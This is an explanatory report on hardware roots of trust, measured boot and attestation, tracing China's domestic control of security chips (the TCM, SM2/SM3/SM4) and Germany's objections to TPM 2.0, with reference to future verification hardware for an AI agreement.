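# China's insistence on domestic control of hardware roots of trust, and what it means for shared AI verification hardware

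## What a root of trust is and who can control it

A root of trust is the part of a computer that its users have to trust without proof. It consists of some hardware, the firmware that runs on it (low-level software that ships inside a device's chips) and a secret key. Every other check on the machine depends on these. If they work properly, the owner or somebody in another country can find out which software the machine has loaded, but the checks may still pass if they don't. Since about 2000, the Chinese government has refused to let foreign firms control the root of trust in the country's sensitive computers. It has restricted foreign security chips and written its own standards, and a Chinese firm has put Chinese keys into American-designed processors. The same dispute over who controls the root would arise if China and the United States ever used chips to check each other's compliance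 with an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

### Hashes, signatures and the root itself

Roots of trust use ordinary cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash. The owner of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, firm or device.

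The best-known hardware of this kind is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in most business computers. Its specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body founded mostly by US firms. The group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes roots of trust as "system elements that must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009) used slightly softer wording, saying that misbehaviour "may not be detected". Under either wording, outside testing cannot establish whether a root is trustworthy. The group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) adds that a root of trust cannot create meaningful evidence about itself, so somebody else has to vouch for it.

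The group divides the root into functions for measuring, storing and reporting. The TPM handles storing and reporting, but measuring normally begins in the computer's main processor, which runs a short block of start-up code that the TPM's supplier did not write and cannot guarantee. So even in a simple PC, the root of trust comes from more than one company.

### Measured boot

A measurement is a hash of a piece of code or data. In a measured boot, each piece of code from power-on onward measures the next one and records the result in the TPM before starting it (Osborn and Challener, 2013).

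Take a computer that starts in three stages: firmware, boot loader (the program that finds and starts the operating system) and kernel (the operating system's core). When the user presses the power button, the processor runs the start-up code. That code hashes the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and only then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same with the boot loader, and the boot loader with the kernel. The TPM keeps the results in registers, each just large enough for one hash. No program can write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to "extend" the register, which means

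new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero and the measurements are m₁, m₂ and m₃, it finishes at H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃). Each value goes into the calculation of the next, so a change anywhere carries through to the end.

In a simplified example, every measurement is a two-digit number, and H joins the old value to the measurement and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The measurements are 41 for the firmware, 17 for the boot loader and 68 for the kernel. An attacker then swaps in a boot loader whose measurement is 52.

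| Register | Normal boot | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| At power-on | 00 | 00 |
| After the firmware's measurement | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| After the boot loader's measurement | 4117 → 43 | 4152 → 78 |
| After the kernel's measurement | 4368 → 03 | 7868 → 11 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ. Order also matters, since the same three measurements end at 08 if the last two are swapped. The altered boot loader can't avoid detection by changing its own measurement, because the firmware took that measurement before the boot loader ran. It can only report a false measurement for the next stage, which works against the toy function. If it reports 60 for the kernel instead of 68, the register ends at 03 again and the machine looks healthy. The protection therefore depends on the strength of the hash function, and with SHA-256 an attacker would need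 something like 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find such a number.

It is also only as reliable as the start-up code, which nothing has measured. If that code sends 41 to the TPM whatever firmware it finds, every later value will look right. In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide for makers and operators of network equipment, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay write that one has to assume the first measurement is correct, and that if an attacker can subvert it, none of the others deserve trust.

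Real machines have between eight and twenty-four registers per TPM, so that an operator can update one layer of software without changing the values for the others. Some registers combine thousands of measurements, and a modern operating system does not load its parts in the same order every time, so there may be no single correct final value. The machine therefore keeps a log of the individual measurements outside the TPM. The log is not signed and does not need to be, because anyone can run its entries through the formula and check the result against the value in the register.

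### Attestation and the certificate chain

Attestation is a signed report by which a device proves to a remote party what it is and what software it has loaded. The party doing the checking, called the verifier, first sends a random number that it has never used before. The TPM combines the contents of its registers with that number and signs the result using a private key that never leaves the chip. The machine then returns this signed package, called a quote, along with the log.

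The verifier then checks the signature and looks for its own random number, since a different one would suggest that the machine had replayed an old report from a time when it was clean. It recomputes the register values from the log and compares the log's entries with a list of expected hashes, which usually comes from the software's supplier. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the device if any of these checks fails or the answer arrives too late.

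The method has two limits. A quote covers only the measurements made up to the moment the TPM signs it. Checking a running system continuously is a much harder problem, which Fedorkow and colleagues set aside. A perfect match also shows only that the machine loaded a known package unaltered, so a person still has to judge whether that package does what it should.

All of this assumes that the signature comes from a real TPM. Anyone can generate a pair of keys on a laptop and use it to sign invented register values. The endorsement key guards against this. It is unique to one chip and certified by the chip's maker, and it shows that an attestation comes from a genuine device. *Trusted Computing*, a university lecture by Weinhold, describes the usual arrangement, in which the endorsement key is created during manufacture and its private half never leaves the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group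 acknowledges that without a certificate from a trusted body, an endorsement key deserves no more trust than a key made by ordinary software.

The TPM normally creates a separate attestation key to sign quotes, because anyone who collected quotes signed with the endorsement key could track the machine. A certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates) checks that both keys belong to the same chip. It encrypts a secret that the chip can recover only if it holds both keys, and issues a certificate for the attestation key once the chip returns the secret. Makers of network equipment, where privacy matters less, can skip this check and install a certificate with the device's serial number at the factory.

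A verifier can now check the quote by following a chain of signatures. The attestation key signs the quote, a certificate authenticates that key, another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first, and so on up to the maker's root key. No certificate from a higher authority authenticates the root key, so relying on it requires a decision to trust the maker. The verifier must already hold a copy of the root key's public half, and according to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, storing that copy is how a verifier expresses trust in a manufacturer.

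### Recording and blocking

Under measured boot, the Trusted Computing Group allows a machine to enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as the machine reports that state accurately. Whoever reads the report decides what to do next. In secure boot, by contrast, each stage checks the signature on the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. In Weinhold's example, unchangeable code in a smartphone's chip loads only an operating system that the manufacturer has signed.

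Processor makers often offer both. The *Trusted Computing Framework* documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng server chips distinguishes secure boot, which authenticates each layer, from "trusted boot", which measures each layer for remote attestation. A middle option is to have a TPM release a decryption key only when the registers hold a given value. A machine with altered software will then start, but it cannot read its data.

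Under secure boot, the holder of the signing key decides what software the owner may run. Measured boot lets the owner run anything, and power lies with whoever can make others trust the reports of what was loaded.

### The five points of control

There are five points of control over a root of trust: choosing the algorithms, holding the root key and issuing certificates, signing the firmware, manufacturing the chip, and approving it for use. Different firms or countries can control different points.

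The Trusted Computing Group chooses the algorithms for the TPM. Its March 2026 notice, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, announced ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys, two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. A body with this power could choose an algorithm with a weakness that only it knows, then forge the signatures of a user who relied on that algorithm. Algorithms also weaken with age. The older TPM 1.2 can use only the hash function SHA-1, for which researchers have learned to construct two files with the same hash. A hostile supplier could write a harmless program for inspectors and a harmful one for use with the same hash, and no measurement would distinguish them. The choice of algorithms can also exclude people, since a verifier that rejects an algorithm cannot use reports that depend on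 it. TPM 2.0 reduces this problem a little by keeping a separate set of registers for each hash function, so that one chip can record the same boot under SHA-256 and under SM3, its Chinese counterpart.

The holder of the root key can certify any key, including one stored in ordinary software. A program with that key could then sign any register values its author chose, and a remote verifier would believe they came from a genuine chip. The holder could also withhold or revoke certificates, cutting off a user's genuine machines from every service that requires attestation. Owners can partly avoid this dependence. The IETF notes that they may want to run their own endorser, which vouches only for machines they own, and Fedorkow and colleagues suggest physical inspection and programming in a secure location for owners who would rather not rely on the manufacturer's keys. These options help owners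 check their own machines, but they are of little use to an outsider who wants to check the owner, because the party under suspicion would be issuing the certificates.

Whoever holds the firmware-signing key has control for as long as the device lasts. The firmware inside a security chip can change after sale, and in the usual design the chip accepts any version with the right signature. The same is true of a security processor, a small separate processor inside a larger chip that holds keys, checks firmware and signs attestations. A buyer who takes the chip apart at delivery therefore can't tell what firmware it will run later. The key's holder could sign a version that reports clean values whatever the machine is running, and the chip would still present those reports under its original, valid certificate. The holder could send that version to only one customer, or withhold the fix for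 a known flaw from a customer it disfavours.

A dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of every endorsement key, weaken the random number generator to make the keys guessable later, or add a circuit that responds to a hidden command. A chip that follows the specification generates its keys internally and never exposes them, but a buyer has to trust that the chip follows it. Fedorkow and colleagues warn of a simpler risk at assembly: if a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit machine, the TPM's reports may be indistinguishable from authentic ones. Firms that mount chips on boards, and people with access to the finished machines, therefore have some of the manufacturer's power over the root of trust.

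Official approval exists because users cannot inspect a root of trust themselves. The Trusted Computing Group expects confidence to come in part from "technical evaluation by competent experts", and a chip's certificate can include the level of assurance it reached. Under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme, a laboratory tests a product against a document that defines exactly what is under test. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI ST33TPHF2XI2C Security Target* (Collart, 2026) is such a document for two TPMs from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. It covers firmware 1.771 and 2.771, whereas its first version, from 2022, covered firmware 1.769. This kind of approval applies to particular firmware, so a later update is not covered until it is reviewed. The authority that grants approval could pass a chip with a flaw that its own country's intelligence service knows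 how to exploit. It could demand design documents as a condition of review and search them for weaknesses. It could also reject a sound foreign chip to help a domestic producer, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from a refusal on security grounds.

These powers are unequal. The manufacturer has the most, because a hidden circuit can defeat everything that runs on top of it, but the manufacturer has to plant the circuit before delivery and runs some risk that a laboratory will find it. The holder of the firmware key has almost as much power and can wait for the right moment to use it. Choosing the algorithms gives much less power if someone else builds the chip. A country that runs its own ciphers on a foreign security processor is protected against flaws in foreign algorithms, but against little else. Taking over one of the five points does not reduce the power of whoever holds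 the other four.

A state that used hardware to check compliance with an AI agreement would act as the verifier, reading signed reports about what another state's computers had loaded. The nearest established pattern comes from Fedorkow and colleagues, who describe two routers that do not yet trust each other. Each router challenges the other, and each carries signed reference values for its own software and a selection of root certificates it will accept. This works because an administrator has already chosen those roots, but two rival governments have no administrator above them. Washington would want to know whether a Chinese authority had certified keys held in software, and Beijing would want to know what firmware changes an American company could sign a year after installation. Each government will ask who holds all five points, and neither has much reason to accept the other as the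 holder.

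## 1999 to 2012: import rules and China's own security chip

Official approval was the first of the five points of control that China's government secured. On 7 October 1999 the State Council, the country's cabinet, adopted Order 273, the original version of its current *商用密码管理条例* (2023), or Regulations on Commercial Cryptography. Koops (2013), a survey of cryptography laws, dates the order's publication to 15 October, eight days after it took effect. In Chinese law, commercial cryptography means cryptography that protects information other than state secrets, so it covers far more than commerce.

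*Casting a wide net* (Cloutier and Cohen, 2011) explains to exporters that the order barred anyone from developing, making, selling, using, importing, exporting or repairing a commercial encryption product without approval. Offenders risked fines, seizure of equipment and, in some cases, prosecution. The definition of commercial encryption products covered those used for the "security authentication" of information as well as those used to encrypt it, which later mattered for the TPM.

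The body that gave approval was first known in English as the State Encryption Management Commission and later as the State Cryptography Administration. Most writers on trusted computing call it OSCCA, after the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration. Its officials acknowledged working with the Ministry of State Security, China's spy service, according to the newspaper report *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade* (Forney, 2000).

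Strict enforcement would have kept Windows 2000 out of China, and American companies lobbied against the order. In March 2000 the commission gave way in a four-point circular. Only highly specialised encryption products, or "black boxes", had to be designed in China. The commission excluded mobile phones, Windows and web browsers from the rules, and promised that users would not have to deposit their keys with a third party. This became the "core function" test, under which the rules apply to a product only if encryption is its main purpose. OSCCA confirmed in 2010 that it still used the test, according to the European Chamber's *Meeting with Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA) Regarding Bulletin 18* (2010). Cloutier and Cohen point out that such statements came from bodies below the State Council. These statements described how officials meant to enforce the order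 but did not change its text, so companies were relying on a policy that could change quickly.

OSCCA's 2005 sales rules prohibited the sale of foreign-made encryption products or, as Cloutier and Cohen read them, at least required prior authorisation. Foreign firms also faced an apparently unwritten restriction on ownership. ECIPE's *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*, an entry in the Brussels think tank's database of trade restrictions, relays reports that only Chinese-owned companies could get certification in practice, and that OSCCA excluded foreign-owned companies even if they were incorporated in China. The law firm Covington had the same impression. According to its *China Revises Rules on Commercial Encryption Products* (2017), no foreign-invested company had obtained approval to make or distribute these products in the regime's eighteen years. Neither source cites a published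 clause against foreign owners. Foreign-invested companies could, however, apply for permits to import and use foreign encryption hardware themselves if they showed a business need.

### The TPM becomes an encryption product

The order of 1999 does not mention the TPM, whose first specification appeared in 2001. Chinese officials were already uneasy about foreign chips that could identify themselves, because in 1999 Intel had given its Pentium III processor a serial number that others could check over the internet. A study for the German economics ministry by Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues (2008), *Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie*, describes the reaction as a shock. It says the government and the armed forces disconnected their PCs from the internet, and in the following years shut Intel and especially Microsoft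 out of tenders worth billions of dollars. The study cites no document for either claim, but it explains why a chip designed to report on its host would attract attention.

The dispute over the TPM began in April 2006, when official sources reported that Hewlett-Packard and Dell were selling PCs in China with foreign-made TPMs. Further inquiries showed that both companies also supplied software to switch the chip on. They replied that the TPM could only identify users and could not encrypt, but this was a weak defence because the 1999 definition also covered authentication. Chinese academics and market researchers called the machines a threat to national industry and demanded tighter rules. OSCCA then ruled that a TPM was a commercial encryption product. Büllingen and colleagues place the ruling in 2006, whereas ECIPE says that OSCCA began treating TPMs as core encryption products in 2007.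 The later date fits the rules of March 2007, under which Chinese citizens and companies could freely use only approved products made in China.

In response, Hewlett-Packard and Dell stopped selling their TPM models in China, while ASUS and Sony kept the feature and fitted chips from Sinosun, a Chinese security company. By 2008 OSCCA had issued about 300 licences to sell encryption products. Lenovo, Sinosun and Jetway, a Wuhan firm, held the three that were for TPMs. Büllingen and colleagues suspect that the agency wanted to keep tight control, though they also report the view that three suppliers were enough for competition.

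These suppliers could also count on government customers. From 2006 the Ministry of Public Security sorted information systems into five levels of sensitivity. According to ECIPE, systems at level three and above could use only products from Chinese security companies, with Chinese intellectual property in their key components. Büllingen and colleagues give an estimate of five million "safe" PCs for the Chinese market in 2008, with the public sector accounting for about 70% of demand.

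### From a Chinese-made TPM to the TCM

At this stage a Chinese company could satisfy the rules by making an American-designed chip. Lenovo and Sinosun released chips in 2005 that followed the TPM 1.2 specification, and OSCCA used that specification to test them. OSCCA controlled manufacture and approval, but the Trusted Computing Group still chose the algorithms. Jetway had gone further by making a chip that was incompatible with the TPM, and it planned to redevelop everything above the chip, including the operating system. The army was interested, but Büllingen and colleagues could not find a company that used the chip.

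Lenovo hoped to expand abroad and wanted its products to work with foreign ones, while Jetway wanted Chinese hardware to have sole access to the operating system. About 120 companies, universities and public bodies formed the China Trusted Computing Group in 2005, but they could not agree on a binding plan for standards.

In 2006 China set up a separate group for the cryptography of trusted computing. In December 2007 it issued the *Functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform for trusted computing*, which defined the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, attributes the effort to security concerns and a wish for independent intellectual property. The US embassy in Beijing (2008) described overlapping motives more harshly in a cable written during a trade dispute. The embassy saw the TCM as one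 of several programmes to promote domestic standards, control sensitive technology and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, often with little regard for practicality.

The specification grew into a family of standards. Those marked GM/T are cryptography industry standards, and those marked GB/T are recommended national standards.

- GM/T 0011 describes the platform's architecture and functions. The current edition, GM/T 0011-2023, replaced that of 2012 and took effect in June 2024.
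- GM/T 0012 defines the chip's commands. GM/T 0012-2020 replaced the 2012 edition and took effect in July 2021.
- GM/T 0013 sets out how to test a chip against the other two. The original edition, GM/T 0013-2012, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Beijing university and three companies: Nationz, Legend and Tongfang.
- GB/T 29829 is the national version of the 2007 specification. It dates from 2013, and the current edition from 2022.

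### SM2, SM3 and SM4

The TCM's main technical novelty is its Chinese algorithms. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), a talk by two staff of the testing laboratory atsec, matches each algorithm with a Western competitor.

SM3 is a hash function with a 256-bit output, like SHA-256. SM4 is a block cipher, which encrypts and decrypts data in fixed-size blocks with the same secret key. Its blocks and key are each 128 bits long, as in AES-128, the most widely used Western cipher.

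SM2 is a public-key system whose nearest equivalent is ECDSA on the P-256 curve. Both use points on an elliptic curve, where adding two points gives another point on the curve. A starting point G is public. The owner picks a secret 256-bit number d and publishes the point P = dG, which is the sum of d copies of G. Computing P from d is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover d from P on an ordinary computer. P has two 256-bit coordinates, so the public key is 512 bits long.

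To sign a message, the owner computes e, a hash of the message together with data about the signer, and picks a fresh random number k. If x is the first coordinate of the point kG, the signature is the pair

r = e + x

s = (k − rd) / (1 + d)

where all arithmetic is modulo n, the number of points that multiples of G can reach. The recipient doesn't know k or d but can compute sG + (r + s)P. Since P = dG, this equals (s(1 + d) + rd)G, which is kG. The recipient takes its first coordinate, adds e and checks that the result is r.

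As a small example, let n = 97, d = 12, k = 30 and e = 40, and let the first coordinate of 30G be 25. Then r = 25 + 40 = 65. Since rd = 780, which is 4 modulo 97, s = (30 − 4)/13 = 2. The recipient computes 2G + 67P = 806G, which equals 30G because 806 is 30 modulo 97. Adding its first coordinate, 25, to e gives 65, which matches r.

ECDSA uses the same inputs but computes s as (e + rd)/k, with r equal to x alone. The difference gives neither scheme an obvious security advantage, but it makes their signatures incompatible, so software that supports only ECDSA will reject a valid SM2 signature.

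The 2007 TCM specification relied on SM2 and SM3, which the government did not publish until 2010. For about three years, then, a foreign company could not have built a TCM from public documents even if OSCCA had been willing to license it. The government had released SM4 in 2006 for wireless networks, and it became an industry standard in 2012.

### How the TCM differs from TPM 1.2

| | TPM 1.2 | First-generation TCM |
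|---|---|---|
| Public-key algorithm | RSA, with a 2,048-bit endorsement key | SM2, with a 256-bit private key |
| Hash function | SHA-1, 160-bit output | SM3, 256-bit output |
| Block cipher | No command for encrypting a user's data with one | SM4, 128-bit key, with commands to encrypt and decrypt |
| Certificates | One for the endorsement key and one for each attestation key | One for the endorsement key, then separate ones for a signing key and an encryption key |
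| Typical commands | TPM_Extend, TPM_Quote, TPM_Seal, TPM_SHA1Start | TCM_Extend, TCM_Quote, TCM_Seal, TCM_SM3Start |
| Compatibility | Works with software written for the TPM | Needs its own drivers, and verifiers that accept SM2 and SM3 |

As the command names suggest, the TCM largely follows the TPM's design but uses different algorithms. It extends its registers exactly as a TPM does. The next generation also resembles its TPM counterpart, since the commands in GM/T 0012-2020 begin with "TCM2_" and follow the naming of TPM 2.0. On paper, the first TCM was stronger than TPM 1.2, because SM3 has no known weakness like those of SHA-1.

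The certificates differ more. Chinese public-key systems normally give each user two key pairs. The user's device generates the signing pair, and nobody else holds its private key. A key management centre generates the encryption pair, keeps a copy and sends the pair to the user. The TCM follows this pattern with a platform identity key for signing and a platform encryption key. It has two commands for activating the encryption key and its certificate, and TPM 1.2 has no equivalent of either command. Whoever runs the centre can read data encrypted to the platform encryption key but can't forge the machine's attestations. For the encryption key, this comes close to the third-party deposit that the March 2000 circular had ruled out.

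### What moved into Chinese hands

With the TCM, all five points of control over the security chip itself were in China. The state chose the algorithms, and Chinese companies made the chips and wrote their firmware. Under GM/T 0011-2023, the manufacturer generates the endorsement key, and "a trusted party" signs the certificate before anyone uses the machine. The standard doesn't name that party in its description of platform identity. The 2005 production rules may have given the government more control. Cloutier and Cohen report that manufacturers selling to public bodies had to submit encryption keys to the State Cryptography Administration, but they don't specify which keys. If these included the endorsement keys, the agency could have impersonated any government machine.

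OSCCA controlled approval just as tightly. According to Li and Liu, it certified products, was the only laboratory that tested them, and supervised the market. An applicant needed a factory and the ability to design the product. A panel of eight to ten experts, at least half of them from outside OSCCA, then examined the product on site. OSCCA would not certify an ordinary chip that ran the Chinese algorithms in software.

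None of this extended to the main processor, which in practice came from Intel or another foreign company, as did most start-up firmware. In GM/T 0011-2023, as in the TPM's design, the processor runs the first start-up code after a reset, and that code sends the TCM its first measurement. Start-up code that sent a false measurement would therefore defeat a TCM as easily as a TPM, and the TCM would sign the false value with a genuine Chinese key. The TCM did protect its users against a foreign chipmaker that kept copies of endorsement keys or withheld certificates, but not against a host that sent false measurements.

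Chinese planners knew about this gap. According to Büllingen and colleagues, the research programme's principles called for Chinese companies to make all core technologies but gave processors and their supporting chips lower priority because domestic companies were too far behind. A PC that the state-owned company Great Wall launched in August 2007 shows the result. It had a Sinosun TPM, a version of Linux and, according to its maker, Chinese components throughout except for the processor. The TPCM, a Chinese module that starts before the main processor, was a later attempt to close the gap.

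### What the law required and what vendors did

The 1999 order set up a licensing system, and OSCCA brought the TPM into it seven or eight years later. From then on, companies could not lawfully sell an unapproved TPM in China, and Chinese users could not lawfully use one. Companies could still sell PCs with no security chip or with an approved chip made in China. Li and Liu note that an approved product had to include the Chinese algorithms but could also offer international ones. Popular accounts often confuse the law with the practices of PC makers. The South China Morning Post, for example, wrote that China had banned foreign TPMs as far back as 1999.

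The general rules also did not require PC makers to fit a TCM. A draft national standard for printers, scanners and copiers would have required one in those devices. In 2023, foreign suppliers objected that replacing TPMs in their more expensive models would cost too much. SESEC reports that the final version, published in September 2024, made the TCM optional.

The rules for imports were less clear. The import catalogue of December 2009 listed nine kinds of product, including encrypting fax machines, telephones and routers, but not TPMs. However, importers needed a licence for anything else that they knew, or should have known, contained encryption technology. A PC with a TPM soldered to its main board would pass the core function test if it was treated as a computer, but fail if it was treated as a carrier of an encryption chip. PC makers lost little by leaving the chip out, whereas customs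 could seize the whole machine if they included it.

China has since removed much of the legal basis for these controls. In September 2017 the State Council stopped requiring makers, sellers and foreign users of encryption products to get approval, and in December the State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局, 2017) repealed the 2005 rules on sales and both sets of 2007 rules on use. The products themselves still needed approval until a new Cryptography Law replaced the regime in 2020.

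Vendors have changed their practice more slowly. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* manual page for one older model, which takes TPM 1.2 or 2.0, lists the TPM as unsupported for customers in China, who can install only a TCM card. A Lenovo page with the same title, for a server with TPM 2.0, still rules out the integrated TPM but allows either a TCM card or a TPM card that Lenovo has qualified. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* lists the same choice, and its *TPM card (for Chinese Mainland only) replacement* covers a similar part for a small server. None of these pages gives a legal reason. Lenovo may have kept the practice after the rules behind it ended because a plug-in card would let it build one main board for the whole world and change only the root of trust.

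The blogger kurtsh (2019) reported that some other manufacturers were selling TPM 2.0 machines in China, and that Microsoft's Surface devices there carried a compatible chip from Nationz. When Windows 11 made TPM 2.0 a requirement in 2021, many Chinese users still had PCs without one and struggled to upgrade. Digital Trends found that Microsoft could approve manufacturers' special-purpose and custom systems that ship without an enabled TPM.

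A Chinese-made TPM does not necessarily work like a foreign one either. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support notes, servers with a Nationz chip cannot use the TPM encryption mode of ESXi, a widely used program for running virtual machines. ESXi trusts a server only if its TPM holds a certificate for the endorsement key, and this Nationz chip has none. The chip can still measure and sign, but ESXi can't confirm that it is genuine. Dell offers a remedy if Chinese law permits it.

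## 2012 to 2015: Windows 8, TPM 2.0 and the objections of Germany and China

The foreign chips that Hewlett-Packard and Dell withdrew from China were built to the TPM 1.2 standard. By 2012 the Trusted Computing Group was drafting a replacement, TPM 2.0, and Microsoft was preparing Windows 8, the first version of Windows that could use it. Microsoft announced that PCs submitted to its certification programme after 1 January 2015 would need the new chip, so governments that bought ordinary office computers would soon be buying TPMs too. German officials objected in detail to the chip's design, and China barred Windows 8 from central government offices without giving a reason. But when TPM 2.0 came up for adoption as an international standard in 2015, China approved it. Germany is not on the published list of countries that approved it.

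### What TPM 2.0 changed

A TPM 1.2 normally arrived switched off. The buyer turned it on and took ownership by setting a single password, which authorised the chip's most important commands. TPM 2.0 splits this authority between three hierarchies. Each has its own password and is a family of keys that the chip derives from a secret number called a seed. The storage hierarchy is for the owner and protects their data. The endorsement hierarchy contains the endorsement key and other keys that could identify the machine. The platform hierarchy is for the firmware that the PC's maker installs.

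The Trusted Computing Group explained in 2020 that the platform hierarchy lets manufacturers use the chip's cryptography regardless of what the operating system supports. For example, a manufacturer might store a key for checking firmware updates there, where neither a careless owner nor a virus could erase it.

The firmware controls this hierarchy because it runs first. The platform password is blank at each restart, and the firmware sets a long random one before it starts the operating system, so the owner's programs can't give commands that need it. The password lets the firmware wipe the storage hierarchy by replacing its seed, which destroys every key the owner has made there. The firmware can also switch off the storage and endorsement hierarchies until the next restart, or replace the endorsement seed, which makes the endorsement key and its certificate useless. A PC maker could therefore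 use the platform hierarchy to lock an owner out, but the password would not let it use the owner's keys or read the data they protect.

TPM 2.0 is also meant to work as soon as the machine does, and nobody has to set it up. According to the Trusted Computing Group, all of its commands are always available, so that programmers can rely on them on any machine that has a TPM.

The change that mattered most to China was that TPM 2.0 let programs choose among algorithms, including Chinese ones. TPM 1.2 had tied its users to RSA and SHA-1. In TPM 2.0 every algorithm has a number, and a program specifies the one it wants when it gives a command. SHA-256 is 0x000B, for instance, and the Chinese algorithm SM3 is 0x0012. China's SM2 and SM4 also have numbers. The main specification is a library from which chip designers pick what they need, and separate documents list what a PC or another kind of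 machine requires. ISO/IEC (2015), the edition that made TPM 2.0 an international standard, cites the Chinese standards for SM2, SM3 and SM4.

A Chinese company could now build a chip that used Chinese algorithms and still followed the international design, which had been impossible when China wrote the TCM specification. Support for SM2 was incomplete at first. The Trusted Computing Group did not add SM2 encryption and decryption until a 2020 draft, based on a proposal from members of its Greater China regional forum.

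### Germany's objections

The German government published its conditions for trusted computing in 2004 and 2007 and restated them more explicitly in a white paper in August 2012. The German national body (2014), which represents the country at ISO and IEC, the organisations that issue the standard, summarised the paper's demands as complete control by the device's owner, freedom of choice, a chip that is off at delivery, and privacy by design. The national body thought the existing standard, based on TPM 1.2, met the government's conditions and the new draft did not.

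The dispute became public on 20 August 2013, when the news site Zeit Online reported on internal government papers. In one, from early 2012, the economics ministry concluded that trusted computing in this form was unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure, according to Redmond Magazine's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0*. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* lists three complaints: the chip was on by default, users could not opt out, and the operating system, meaning Microsoft, controlled it. The last complaint is only partly right, because the designers of TPM 2.0 expected the operating system to manage the owner's passwords but gave the platform hierarchy to the firmware.

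Zeit Online's article also described the technology as a way for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to get into computers. Edward Snowden had begun to expose the agency's surveillance programmes that June. Microsoft went to court, and by 28 August the site had taken the article down and posted a notice that it was contesting an injunction. Members of the Free Software Foundation Europe quoted the notice in a mailing-list thread begun by Chris (2013).

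The BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security, had replied on 21 August. *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?* (Trent, 2013) reprinted the whole statement in rough translation. The agency denied that it was warning the public, companies or the federal administration against Windows 8. It even saw a security benefit for people who could not or did not want to look after their own systems and were willing to trust the manufacturer.

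For the federal administration and critical infrastructure, however, the BSI thought that anyone who ran Windows 8 on a machine with the new chip would lose some control of both the machine and its operating system. It worried mainly that an error by the hardware maker, the operating system maker or the owner could stop a machine from running and, in some cases, leave the hardware permanently unusable. Third parties could also exploit the new mechanisms for sabotage. The agency therefore wanted owners to have full control, including a deliberate choice to turn the chip on and the option to turn it off later.

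Reuters (2013) noted that the BSI had not specified how the loss of control could occur. The agency came closer to an explanation in BSI's *SUSIv8* (2014), its study of secure boot under Windows 8, in which it examined PCs from HP, Dell, Lenovo and the German brand Medion. Secure boot on these machines depends on a chain of keys:

- The platform key, usually the PC maker's, authorises changes to the set of key exchange keys. Each machine has only one platform key.
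- The holders of key exchange keys, including Microsoft, can change two databases in the firmware.
- One database lists the keys and programs that the firmware accepts, and the other lists those that it must reject.

Microsoft might find a flaw in a boot loader and add that loader to the second database through a routine update. Any machine that still depends on the loader will then not start, even if its owner knows about the flaw and has good reasons for keeping the old version. The BSI observed that owners have less freedom to choose an operating system when the hardware maker decides which programs can run. In November 2013 it added to its conclusions that the security gain was moderate.

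### The request to withdraw the standard

Germany took these objections to the international standards committee. The Trusted Computing Group had submitted TPM 2.0 by a fast route that lets an approved industry body put a finished specification to a vote. In comments dated 8 October 2014, the German national body asked for the draft to be withdrawn. The table compares the German body's main technical demands with its reading of the draft.

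| German demand | TPM 2.0 draft |
|---|---|
| The chip is off at delivery, and only the owner can turn it on | Firmware and operating systems can use the chip immediately |
| The owner can refuse any function | The PC's maker decides whether disabling the chip is possible |
| The owner alone controls the chip unless they delegate that power | Some hierarchies are outside the owner's control, and firmware or the operating system can override the owner in others |
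| Every chip can prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is | This feature is optional |
| No outdated cryptography | The draft still permits SHA-1 and sets no minimum length for RSA keys |

In 2008 Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information systems. In its comments, the national body doubted that this right could be upheld on a government computer if somebody else controlled part of it, and feared that German government systems would be "under alien control". It also rejected the argument that companies needed the new design to manage their PCs remotely, because they owned the PCs and could already give themselves any access they wanted.

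Several of the objections concern flexibility. The draft allowed a chip to leave out any command that the standard did not mark as mandatory, so two very different chips could both comply. Compliance would therefore guarantee buyers much less than it had under the earlier standard and the documents around it. The German side suggested a separate profile for general-purpose computers, with an explanation of how the owner kept control at each level. Laboratories could then test chips against the profile.

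The document reads as a collection of comments by several people who did not agree on everything. One comment proposes freezing the 2009 standard, while another points out that the rules for this kind of submission do not allow that and asks for active maintenance instead. In its separate comments on part 4 of the draft, the German national body repeated most of the same points, asked for backward compatibility and called for a complete end to SHA-1. It also complained that the Trusted Computing Group had submitted a replacement without doing the five-year review it owed on the old edition.

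Commercial rivalry does not explain this position well. Infineon, a German company, made TPMs and sat on the Trusted Computing Group's board, so withdrawing the draft would have hurt a domestic producer.

### Could a TPM be a backdoor?

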